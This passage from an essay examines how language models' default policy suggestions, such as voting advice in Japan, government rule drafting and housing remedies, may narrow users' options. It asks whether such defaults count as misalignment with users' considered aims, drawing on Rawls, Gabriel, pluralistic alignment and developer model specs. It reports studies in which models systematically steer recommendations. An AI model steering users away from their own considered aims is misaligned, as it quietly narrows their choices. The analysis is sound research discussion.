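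People may also change little of what a model writes. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text matched their own opinions. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. The models had worked from each person's stated view, so there may have been little to correct. An official who edited a policy memo this lightly would leave the model's choice of levers almost unchanged, unless a colleague noticed that one was missing.

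### Voting advice in Japan

Models giving voting advice can narrow a user's choice even when several parties fit the user equally well. During Japan's general election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall sent five models 36,300 prompts from invented voters (*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, 2026). Each prompt asked the model to recommend one of 11 parties, and most gave the voter's view on one issue, such as defence spending or nuclear power.

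All five models were more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party when the prompt expressed left-leaning views. Opposition to changing the constitution, for example, raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two smaller parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, held similar positions on that issue. When the prompt gave no political view, three of the five models recommended the governing Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of answers, which looks more like a status quo bias than a left-wing one.

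Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Communist recommendations to the sources models can access. The party's website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, are free and open, while Japan's major newspapers restrict AI crawlers. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) gives this as the reason.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. When the researchers turned off web search, left-leaning views still made the models more likely to recommend the Communists. The effect became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely changed in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One version of Grok mostly cited national newspapers and still had one of the strongest pulls towards the Communists. Search results therefore can't be the whole cause, though the party's open website may also have influenced the models by supplying a lot of their training data.

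Models don't favour far-left parties everywhere. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini the policy views of 6,022 respondents to a German election survey. For just under 70% of them, Gemini picked the same party as a formula that compares the positions of voters and parties. It hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW, two parties with left-wing economic policies.

Neither study shows that a model changed a vote. The Japanese study used invented voters, and the German study compared Gemini's recommendations with a formula. Requests for a voting recommendation also seem rare. In the Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, they made up about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude.

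### Models in government drafting

Governments have begun to use models for drafting, but public accounts rarely include the prompt, the model's answer and the final text. *Government by AI?* (Coburn, 2026) reports that the US Transportation Department plans to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and quotes the department's top lawyer as saying, "We want good enough." The lawyer expected a draft to take no more than 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials apparently think AI can do 80% to 90% of the work.

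A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule. The department had not published the rule when ProPublica reported this in January 2026, so outsiders could not tell how much of the model's text remained. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a broader 2025 proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations.

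In both cases, officials had chosen the main lever before they turned to a model. The Transportation Department wanted to write rules, and DOGE wanted to repeal them. A default could still affect the details. For instance, a draft rule on pipeline safety could rely on larger fines, more inspections or better sensors, and a busy official might keep whichever the model suggested first.

The best-known suspected case of a chatbot's default shaping policy is the set of tariffs the US government announced on most of its trading partners in April 2025, but the case is weaker than it looks. For many countries, the government divided the US goods trade deficit with the country by US goods imports from it, then halved the result. If a country sold the United States $100 billion of goods and bought $60 billion, its tariff would be 20%. People soon found that several chatbots gave a similar formula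 when asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would balance trade.

This doesn't show that officials used a chatbot, because the formula is simple enough for a person to invent. It also isn't evidence of a default, since the question already specified tariffs. A better test would be to ask chatbots how the United States should reduce its trade deficit and count how often they suggest tariffs.

### Faster drafts and wider participation

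A first draft's influence can also be useful. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small project in which researchers gave a model goals and limits and had it repeatedly criticise a draft, playing the people the policy would affect, and then revise it. The researchers judged the resulting strategy to reduce violent crime more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a plain request.

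The people who designed the method made this judgement themselves, and they call their project a very small pilot. Virtual stakeholders may also share the model's blind spots, so if a model tends to leave out landlord reform, the tenant it plays may not ask for it either. Real tenants would be a better check, and RAND hopes that AI will help them take part by summarising many public comments and letting people at workshops revise a draft during the session.

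Whether a draft with a narrow range of levers does harm depends on what the official would have used instead. RAND recommends such drafts only for starting a discussion, and compares them with a blank page or existing policy. A small council with no policy staff might otherwise copy last year's plan, so even a predictable list of seven remedies could give it more to consider.

Summaries of public comments carry more risk, because they can leave out levers that people proposed. If 1,000 residents comment on a housing plan and 15 of them suggest a community land trust, a one-page summary could easily omit the idea. A council could check for this by having staff read a random sample of the comments and list the remedies missing from the summary.

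## Whether a default is misalignment with users' considered aims

When a council officer copies a model's first remedy into a memo, the default saves them time if they would have picked the same remedy after reading about all the others. If they would have picked a different one, the default steers the decision away from what they wanted. *Alignment* usually means how well an AI system's behaviour fits what people want from it, so whether this is misalignment depends on which of the officer's wishes count.

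### What considered aims are

A person's *considered aims* are what they would want after taking into account the main options, the relevant facts and their other commitments. Suppose the officer wants rent vouchers, but then learns that most local landlords turn away tenants with vouchers and that the city could build flats on an empty bus depot it owns. The officer also remembers that the council has promised to keep families near their children's schools. If the officer still wants vouchers, then vouchers are a considered aim.

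The definition borrows from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which gives special weight to *considered judgements*, the ones people make with confidence when they are not upset or frightened and don't stand to gain from the answer. Rawls thought that people should adjust these judgements and their general principles until the two fit, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. For example, an officer who believes both that the city should never house people for free and that nobody should sleep outside in January would need to adjust at least one of those beliefs. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, people also weigh rival principles and the arguments for them, which is why the definition includes options they hadn't thought of.

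Rawls was writing about justice, but most requests to a chatbot are about smaller matters, which accounts of *informed preference* fit more closely. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI system that follows informed preferences as one that does what a person would want it to do if they were rational and informed. The philosopher Peter Railton usefully refined the idea of informed preference by asking what the fully informed person would want for their actual, less informed self. For example, an officer who knew everything about housing wouldn't need a memo, but would still want their actual self to get a good one.

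Nobody has full information, so the definition requires only knowledge of the main options and the relevant facts. A considered aim can still be unkind. As Gabriel points out, following Hume, a rational and well-informed person can have almost any goal. An officer who wants rough sleepers out of sight might still want that after learning the options and the facts.

### Six things a model could align with

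Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets of alignment. The table applies them to an officer's prompt, "In one sentence, how should our city reduce rough sleeping?"

| Target | What the model would give the officer |
|---|---|
| Instructions | One sentence that names a remedy, whatever it leaves out |
| Expressed intentions | A remedy that a city could actually carry out |
| Revealed preferences | The kind of remedy the officer has copied into memos before |
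| Informed preferences | The remedy the officer would choose after seeing the alternatives |
| Interests | Whatever is objectively best for the officer |
| Values | A remedy that is morally right by the standards of the officer or of society |

The officer's interests are an odd thing to align a model with here, because the officer's own wellbeing may have little to do with rough sleepers. The contrast between revealed and informed preferences matters more. Developers rely heavily on revealed preferences, such as which of two answers a rater picks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that these preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

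Two of these problems apply to policy levers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes that a preference depends on which options a person currently understands. A rater who compares two answers about vouchers can't show that they would prefer a land trust. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities can become reconciled to deprivation. A tenant who has moved five times in six years may no longer think of a law against eviction, and the same may happen to an official after years of drafts that never mention one.

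Considered aims are closest to what Gabriel calls informed preferences, except that they explicitly include a person's other commitments. Gabriel prefers aligning AI with values, partly because an informed preference can still be unethical.

### An argument that a skewed default is misaligned

The case for calling a default misaligned has four premises:

1. The user has aims beyond the literal request.
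2. The default departs from what those aims would favour once the user had seen the main options.
3. The departure is systematic and comes from training.
4. The user would not endorse it.

If all four are true, the default is misaligned with the user's considered aims. This can happen without the model having hidden goals or the developer intending it, even when the answer follows the user's instructions perfectly.

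### Whether users have such aims

Nearly everyone who asks about rough sleeping wants more than a sentence about it, but the officer may have no aim that bears on the choice between eviction limits and outreach teams. Their preference after a briefing might then depend on who briefed them and which option they heard last, and they would have no considered aim for the model's default to conflict with.

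This objection is right about some users. A reasonable reply is to count an aim as considered only if it is stable. If the officer would choose eviction limits after nine out of ten fair briefings, each with the options in a different order, they have a considered aim that favours eviction limits. If the choice keeps changing with the order, they don't have one, and any sensible default would do. The argument then covers fewer people, but probably still covers most officials with a budget, a deadline and a council to answer to.

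### Better evidence for the favoured lever

A model may put a lever first because it works better. Wu and colleagues found something similar in programming, where GPT-4 used fewer methods than people did but its methods were more often correct. Solar and wind farms replace coal and gas, so many users who saw all 48 of Peter and colleagues' climate topics would still put renewable energy first. For those users, the default matches their considered aims.

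The objection is weaker for levers that are hard to test. Researchers can give vouchers to some families at random and compare them with the rest, but they can't apply a different property law to half the streets in a country. A model that ranks remedies by the amount of published evidence will therefore favour small remedies aimed at households, even if larger ones would work better. Strength of evidence also can't easily explain why nuclear power became rarer in models' answers after post-training, since countries have decades of experience with it.

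Even good evidence only shows what a lever does. If rent control protects sitting tenants but reduces the number of homes to let, a council that cares most about its current tenants and one that wants to attract newcomers could accept the same studies and choose differently. So the objection has to be judged separately for each lever and goal, and a user can't do that if the model's answer leaves out the alternatives.

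### What "concrete" and "efficient" rule out

A user who asks for the most efficient concrete action has arguably already excluded structural change. On this reading, a model that proposes solar panels is following the request, and the departure from the user's considered aims comes from the wording of the request.

"Concrete" still allows structural remedies that a lawyer could draft this week, such as a twelve-month ban on evictions or a transfer of the bus depot to a land trust. "Efficient" is less clear, because it depends on which costs count. A rent cap costs the state very little and landlords a lot, so it looks efficient to a finance officer and inefficient to many economists. People also use both words loosely, to mean something like "don't be vague".

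Peter and colleagues' results all come from "concrete" prompts, so they are weak evidence about the aims of people who ask a plain question. To learn those aims, a researcher would need to compare the plain wording with the "concrete" one and then ask users what they meant to exclude.

### Where the departure comes from

If models mostly follow the framing of a question, the user's wording may cause much of the departure from the user's considered aims. But training also contributes, because it determines how a model responds to wording. For example, a model that leaves out land trusts whenever a prompt contains the word "practical" learned to do so in training.

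Another possibility is that the departure begins in the earliest stage of training, with the text that people have written. Jackson, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large AI Models Have a Prioritization Problem* that models trained to prioritise prevalent information will underrepresent the variety of voices. They suggest changes to the training material, the training objectives, institutional safeguards and the messaging around models.

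Where a default came from arguably matters more for how to fix it than for whether it counts as misalignment. A default that nobody can trace would serve the officer just as badly as one that came from raters. But the argument does require the model to depart from users' considered aims in the same way repeatedly, since a model that left out a random remedy each time would be unreliable rather than misaligned. The evidence for recurring departures is decent for some models and levers and thin for others, and models from different companies don't all lean the same way, so the argument has to be made about one model at a time.

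### What users would endorse

People often approve of having their options filtered. Few patients want a doctor to describe every treatment ever tried, and an officer who saw all 64 of Peter and colleagues' poverty topics might be glad that a model normally mentions three. Someone can wish an answer had included eviction limits and still approve of short answers.

Whether the officer endorses the filter probably depends on why it drops remedies. Most people would accept a filter that drops remedies with poor results, but fewer would accept one that drops remedies because landlords dislike them or raters had never heard of them. Users can't make this distinction if they don't know a filter exists. Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study felt in control of their writing even though the assistant had affected which topics they covered, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence of endorsement.

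An experiment could test whether a model's omissions change people's choices and whether its default departs from their aims. For example, 200 housing officials could each choose a remedy after reading a model's ordinary answer. Half would then read about the main levers the answer omitted, with the evidence for each, while the other half would read more about the levers it included. If 35% of the first group and 15% of the second changed their choice, the omission would account for about 20 percentage points of the first group's switching. The researchers would then ask the people who switched whether they would have wanted the model to mention the omitted levers. Those who said yes would be the best candidates for users whose considered aims the default does not serve.

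### Three views of what a model should do

One view is that a model should serve the request as the user put it. This respects the user's authority over their own question and makes the model predictable. Users who want more can ask for it, but they can't ask for a remedy they have never heard of.

Another view is that the model should serve the officer's informed preferences, meaning what they would want after a proper briefing. This accounts for remedies the officer doesn't know about, but the model has to guess what they would want once briefed. Gabriel compares this approach to applying a corrective lens to the preferences people actually show, and someone has to decide what to correct.

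The remaining view is that the model should show the range of reasonable options and let the user pick. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this *Overton pluralism*, after the political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They count an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. With $\mathcal{R}$ as the set of reasonable pairs, the window is

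$$W(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in \mathcal{R}\,\}$$

and a model is Overton-pluralistic if it gives all of $W(x)$, either as a set of answers or as one answer that combines them.

It is hard to decide which answers belong in the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. Suppose 35% of people name new building as the best remedy for high rents, 25% vouchers, 22% rent control, 15% looser planning rules and 3% land trusts. Land trusts would meet a 2% threshold but not a 5% one. Suggestive evidence could also justify including them, but somebody would have to judge that evidence. If the window is too wide, the model presents weak ideas as equal to strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models struggled to do this.

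Overton pluralism also needs long answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that ordinary alignment may already suit Overton pluralism, because longer answers typically share a few perspectives. A few may still not be enough, since an answer could describe three kinds of shelter and never mention rents. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give a range of perspectives directly. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their outputs.

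### A mayor, an institute and a legislature

A mayor with no power to tax might ask a model how to reduce rough sleeping. The full range of reasonable options includes a national wealth tax, which the mayor can't introduce. The model should leave it out, and a researcher who counted the omission as a bias against redistribution would be wrong. Informed preference is the best standard for this case, provided the model has accurate information about the city's powers. Without that information, the model should request it or mark which remedies need national legislation. The answer should still include some structural remedies, because many cities can change planning rules or decide who gets public land.

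If a free-market institute asks a model for ways to lower rents, its considered aims will probably favour looser planning rules over rent control, even after it has read the case for both, because belief in markets is one of its commitments. A model would serve the institute badly by proposing social housing, as most of Rozado's chat models did, or by assuming that the institute would support rent control if it were better informed.

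The institute needs what Sorensen and colleagues call *steerable pluralism*, the ability to reflect a given perspective faithfully when asked. Faithfulness can be hard to judge from a model's outputs alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies models that have to follow an organisation's own policy, found that in one domain models with very different scores for following the policy's reasoning had similar accuracy in their outputs. A model could therefore recommend vouchers, as a market economist would, but give the wrong reasons, which would embarrass the institute in a public debate. The institute also has some use for the wider range, because it would want to know the best evidence against its proposal.

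A legislature whose members disagree is the hardest case for informed preference, because the legislature as a whole may not have one. Suppose it has three blocs of equal size.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vouchers | New building | Rent control |
| B | New building | Rent control | Vouchers |
| C | Rent control | Vouchers | New building |

Two of the three blocs prefer vouchers to new building, two prefer new building to rent control, and two prefer rent control to vouchers. Whichever policy the model recommends, a majority prefers another. More information doesn't help if the blocs disagree about goals. Answering the request as worded isn't much better, because whoever types it chooses the framing for everyone else. Presenting the range of reasonable options suits a legislature best, and is roughly what a parliamentary research service already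 does.

No single rule works for all three users. A default that serves the mayor well would give the legislature a short and slanted list. The model should use what it knows about the user, and show a wider range of options when it knows little or when several people with different aims will rely on the answer. Such answers would take longer to read, since a one-line question from a stranger would get a paragraph.

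### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, now uses language close to that of considered aims. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version dated 29 October 2026 and built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

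*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to policy advice. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out considerations but must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret an angry email.

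For the council officer, this means fulfilling the request and mentioning what the officer may have overlooked. It combines the first view's respect for instructions with some of the concern for informed preference. The email example gives little guidance on harder cases, such as whether a land trust counts as an overlooked option or an unwanted political suggestion. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

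*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should attend to the goals behind a request while respecting people's right to make their own decisions. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information and generally avoid volunteering opinions.

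Anthropic also tests for even-handedness by comparing Claude's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. Fortune (2025) reports these scores, all for models that their developers have since replaced:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Such a test can detect a model that argues well for rent control and badly against it, but not a model's defaults. The requests name the issue, so a model could get full marks even if it would never mention rent control to someone who only asked why rents are high.

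### US federal rules on neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on what it called "woke AI" in the federal government. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models. The first of two principles, *truth-seeking*, requires models to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

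Agencies had to write these principles into their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 and give staff a way to report violations. They must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

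Agencies have since taken different approaches. In late September 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its own AI contract clause without most of the draft's language about unbiased principles and partisan judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make reasonable efforts to have models answer factual questions accurately. The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and can suspend a model at any time. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that the Pentagon issued about three weeks after the GSA clause, in October, so that its buyers can put the principles into contracts and enforce them.

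These rules would miss most of the defaults that researchers have found. A lean that comes from raters' tastes isn't intentional, so the ban on intentionally encoding judgements doesn't clearly apply. The duty of truth-seeking covers facts and analysis, but a recommendation is only partly made up of these. The clause on unsolicited content could apply, but unhelpfully. If an official asks how to reduce rough sleeping and the model proposes limits on evictions, a test might flag the proposal as ideological. The test would be much less likely to flag a proposal for a shelter app, although that also reflects a view about what the problem is.

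### Whether neutrality pushes out contested proposals

A model can be neutral between two parties and still favour remedies that neither party objects to. Suppose a base model is equally likely to propose vouchers, eviction limits or looser planning rules, and the developer rewards each answer according to how many people on the left and right approve of it. The table applies Dierking and colleagues' formula to invented approval rates, with $\beta = 10$.

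| Remedy | Left approves | Right approves | Share of answers if the average approval counts | Share of answers if only the lower approval counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | 60% | 60% | 45% | 93% |
| Eviction limits | 85% | 25% | 27% | 3% |
| Looser planning rules | 30% | 80% | 27% | 5% |

If the developer rewards average approval, the two contested remedies together still make up about 55% of answers. That share falls to about 7% if the developer tries to avoid offending either side by counting only the lower of the two parties' approval rates. This rule treats the parties equally, since each loses its favourite, but it hurts users on both sides who would have chosen a contested remedy after seeing it. Real developers reward many things at once, so the effect in practice would be weaker.

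Tests based on party positions add to the problem because they don't cover remedies that no large party supports, so a developer can't improve a model's score by having it mention land trusts, for example.

Neutrality can also have the opposite effect, because when a user names a contested remedy, a balanced answer has to explain the case for it, which some readers will not have heard before. The risk is mainly in open questions, where a model can look balanced by leaving out contested remedies. The evidence that this happens is only suggestive, since basic income became more common after post-training despite its many opponents.

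Fortune reports that Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude include avoiding unsolicited political opinions, using neutral terms and being able to describe opposing views well enough to pass as a supporter. A researcher could easily test the effect of such instructions directly by asking the same open questions with and without them and counting how often each policy lever appears. If eviction limits and planning reform both become rarer with the instructions, the push for neutrality is narrowing the range of policies the model suggests.

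### A simulated citizens' assembly

A developer could train a model towards the preferences of a whole population instead of neutrality between parties. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues propose this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They base their procedure on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations, but they have language models play the citizens.

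The researchers start with a set of questions, each with two possible outcomes, $o_1$ and $o_2$. For each question $q$, they draw $K$ citizen profiles from census data, with details such as age, gender and occupation. A model answers as each citizen $c$ and casts a vote $v_c$. The share of votes for $o_1$ is

$$\hat{p}(o_1 \succ o_2 \mid q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[v_c = o_1]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the citizen votes for $o_1$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers then train a model so that its own preferences match these shares. They report that this reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios.

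The proposal has two advantages over using raters hired by a developer. The target is explicit, so critics can inspect and change it. It also preserves disagreement, because a vote of 55 to 45 trains the model towards only a slight preference.

Its biggest weakness is that the citizens are language models, which may share a model's blind spots, as RAND's virtual stakeholders may. Increasing $K$ from 100 to 10,000 makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct a bias the simulated citizens share. Short profiles can also reduce people to stereotypes, and Sorensen and colleagues raise this risk about steering models towards broadly defined groups.

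The procedure also leaves out most of what makes an assembly's judgement considered. The simulated citizens vote one at a time on two given outcomes. They don't hear witnesses, argue with each other or propose a third option, so the result is closer to an opinion poll. In France, 150 randomly chosen citizens spent months on climate policy and in 2020 put forward 149 proposals, which a vote between two given outcomes couldn't have produced. Some of the proposals were more radical than the government was willing to accept.

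A simulated assembly can inherit the problems of real ones. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), citing earlier research, notes that consensus may be impossible or undesirable and that organisers can bias the choice of both citizens and topics. In the simulation, whoever writes the pairs of outcomes can bias the topics in the same way, and whoever picks the census decides whether the citizens are American, Swedish or from the whole world.

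Even a perfect assembly would give the considered aims of a population, which may differ from those of the person asking. The free-market institute and a tenants' union would both get the average citizen's view of rents. Gabriel argues that when people hold different reasonable beliefs, the task is to find fair principles that they can all endorse on reflection. A population average might meet that standard for a model that gives everyone the same answer. But it seems a poor reason to give the institute and the union the same advice when each has told the model what it wants to achieve.
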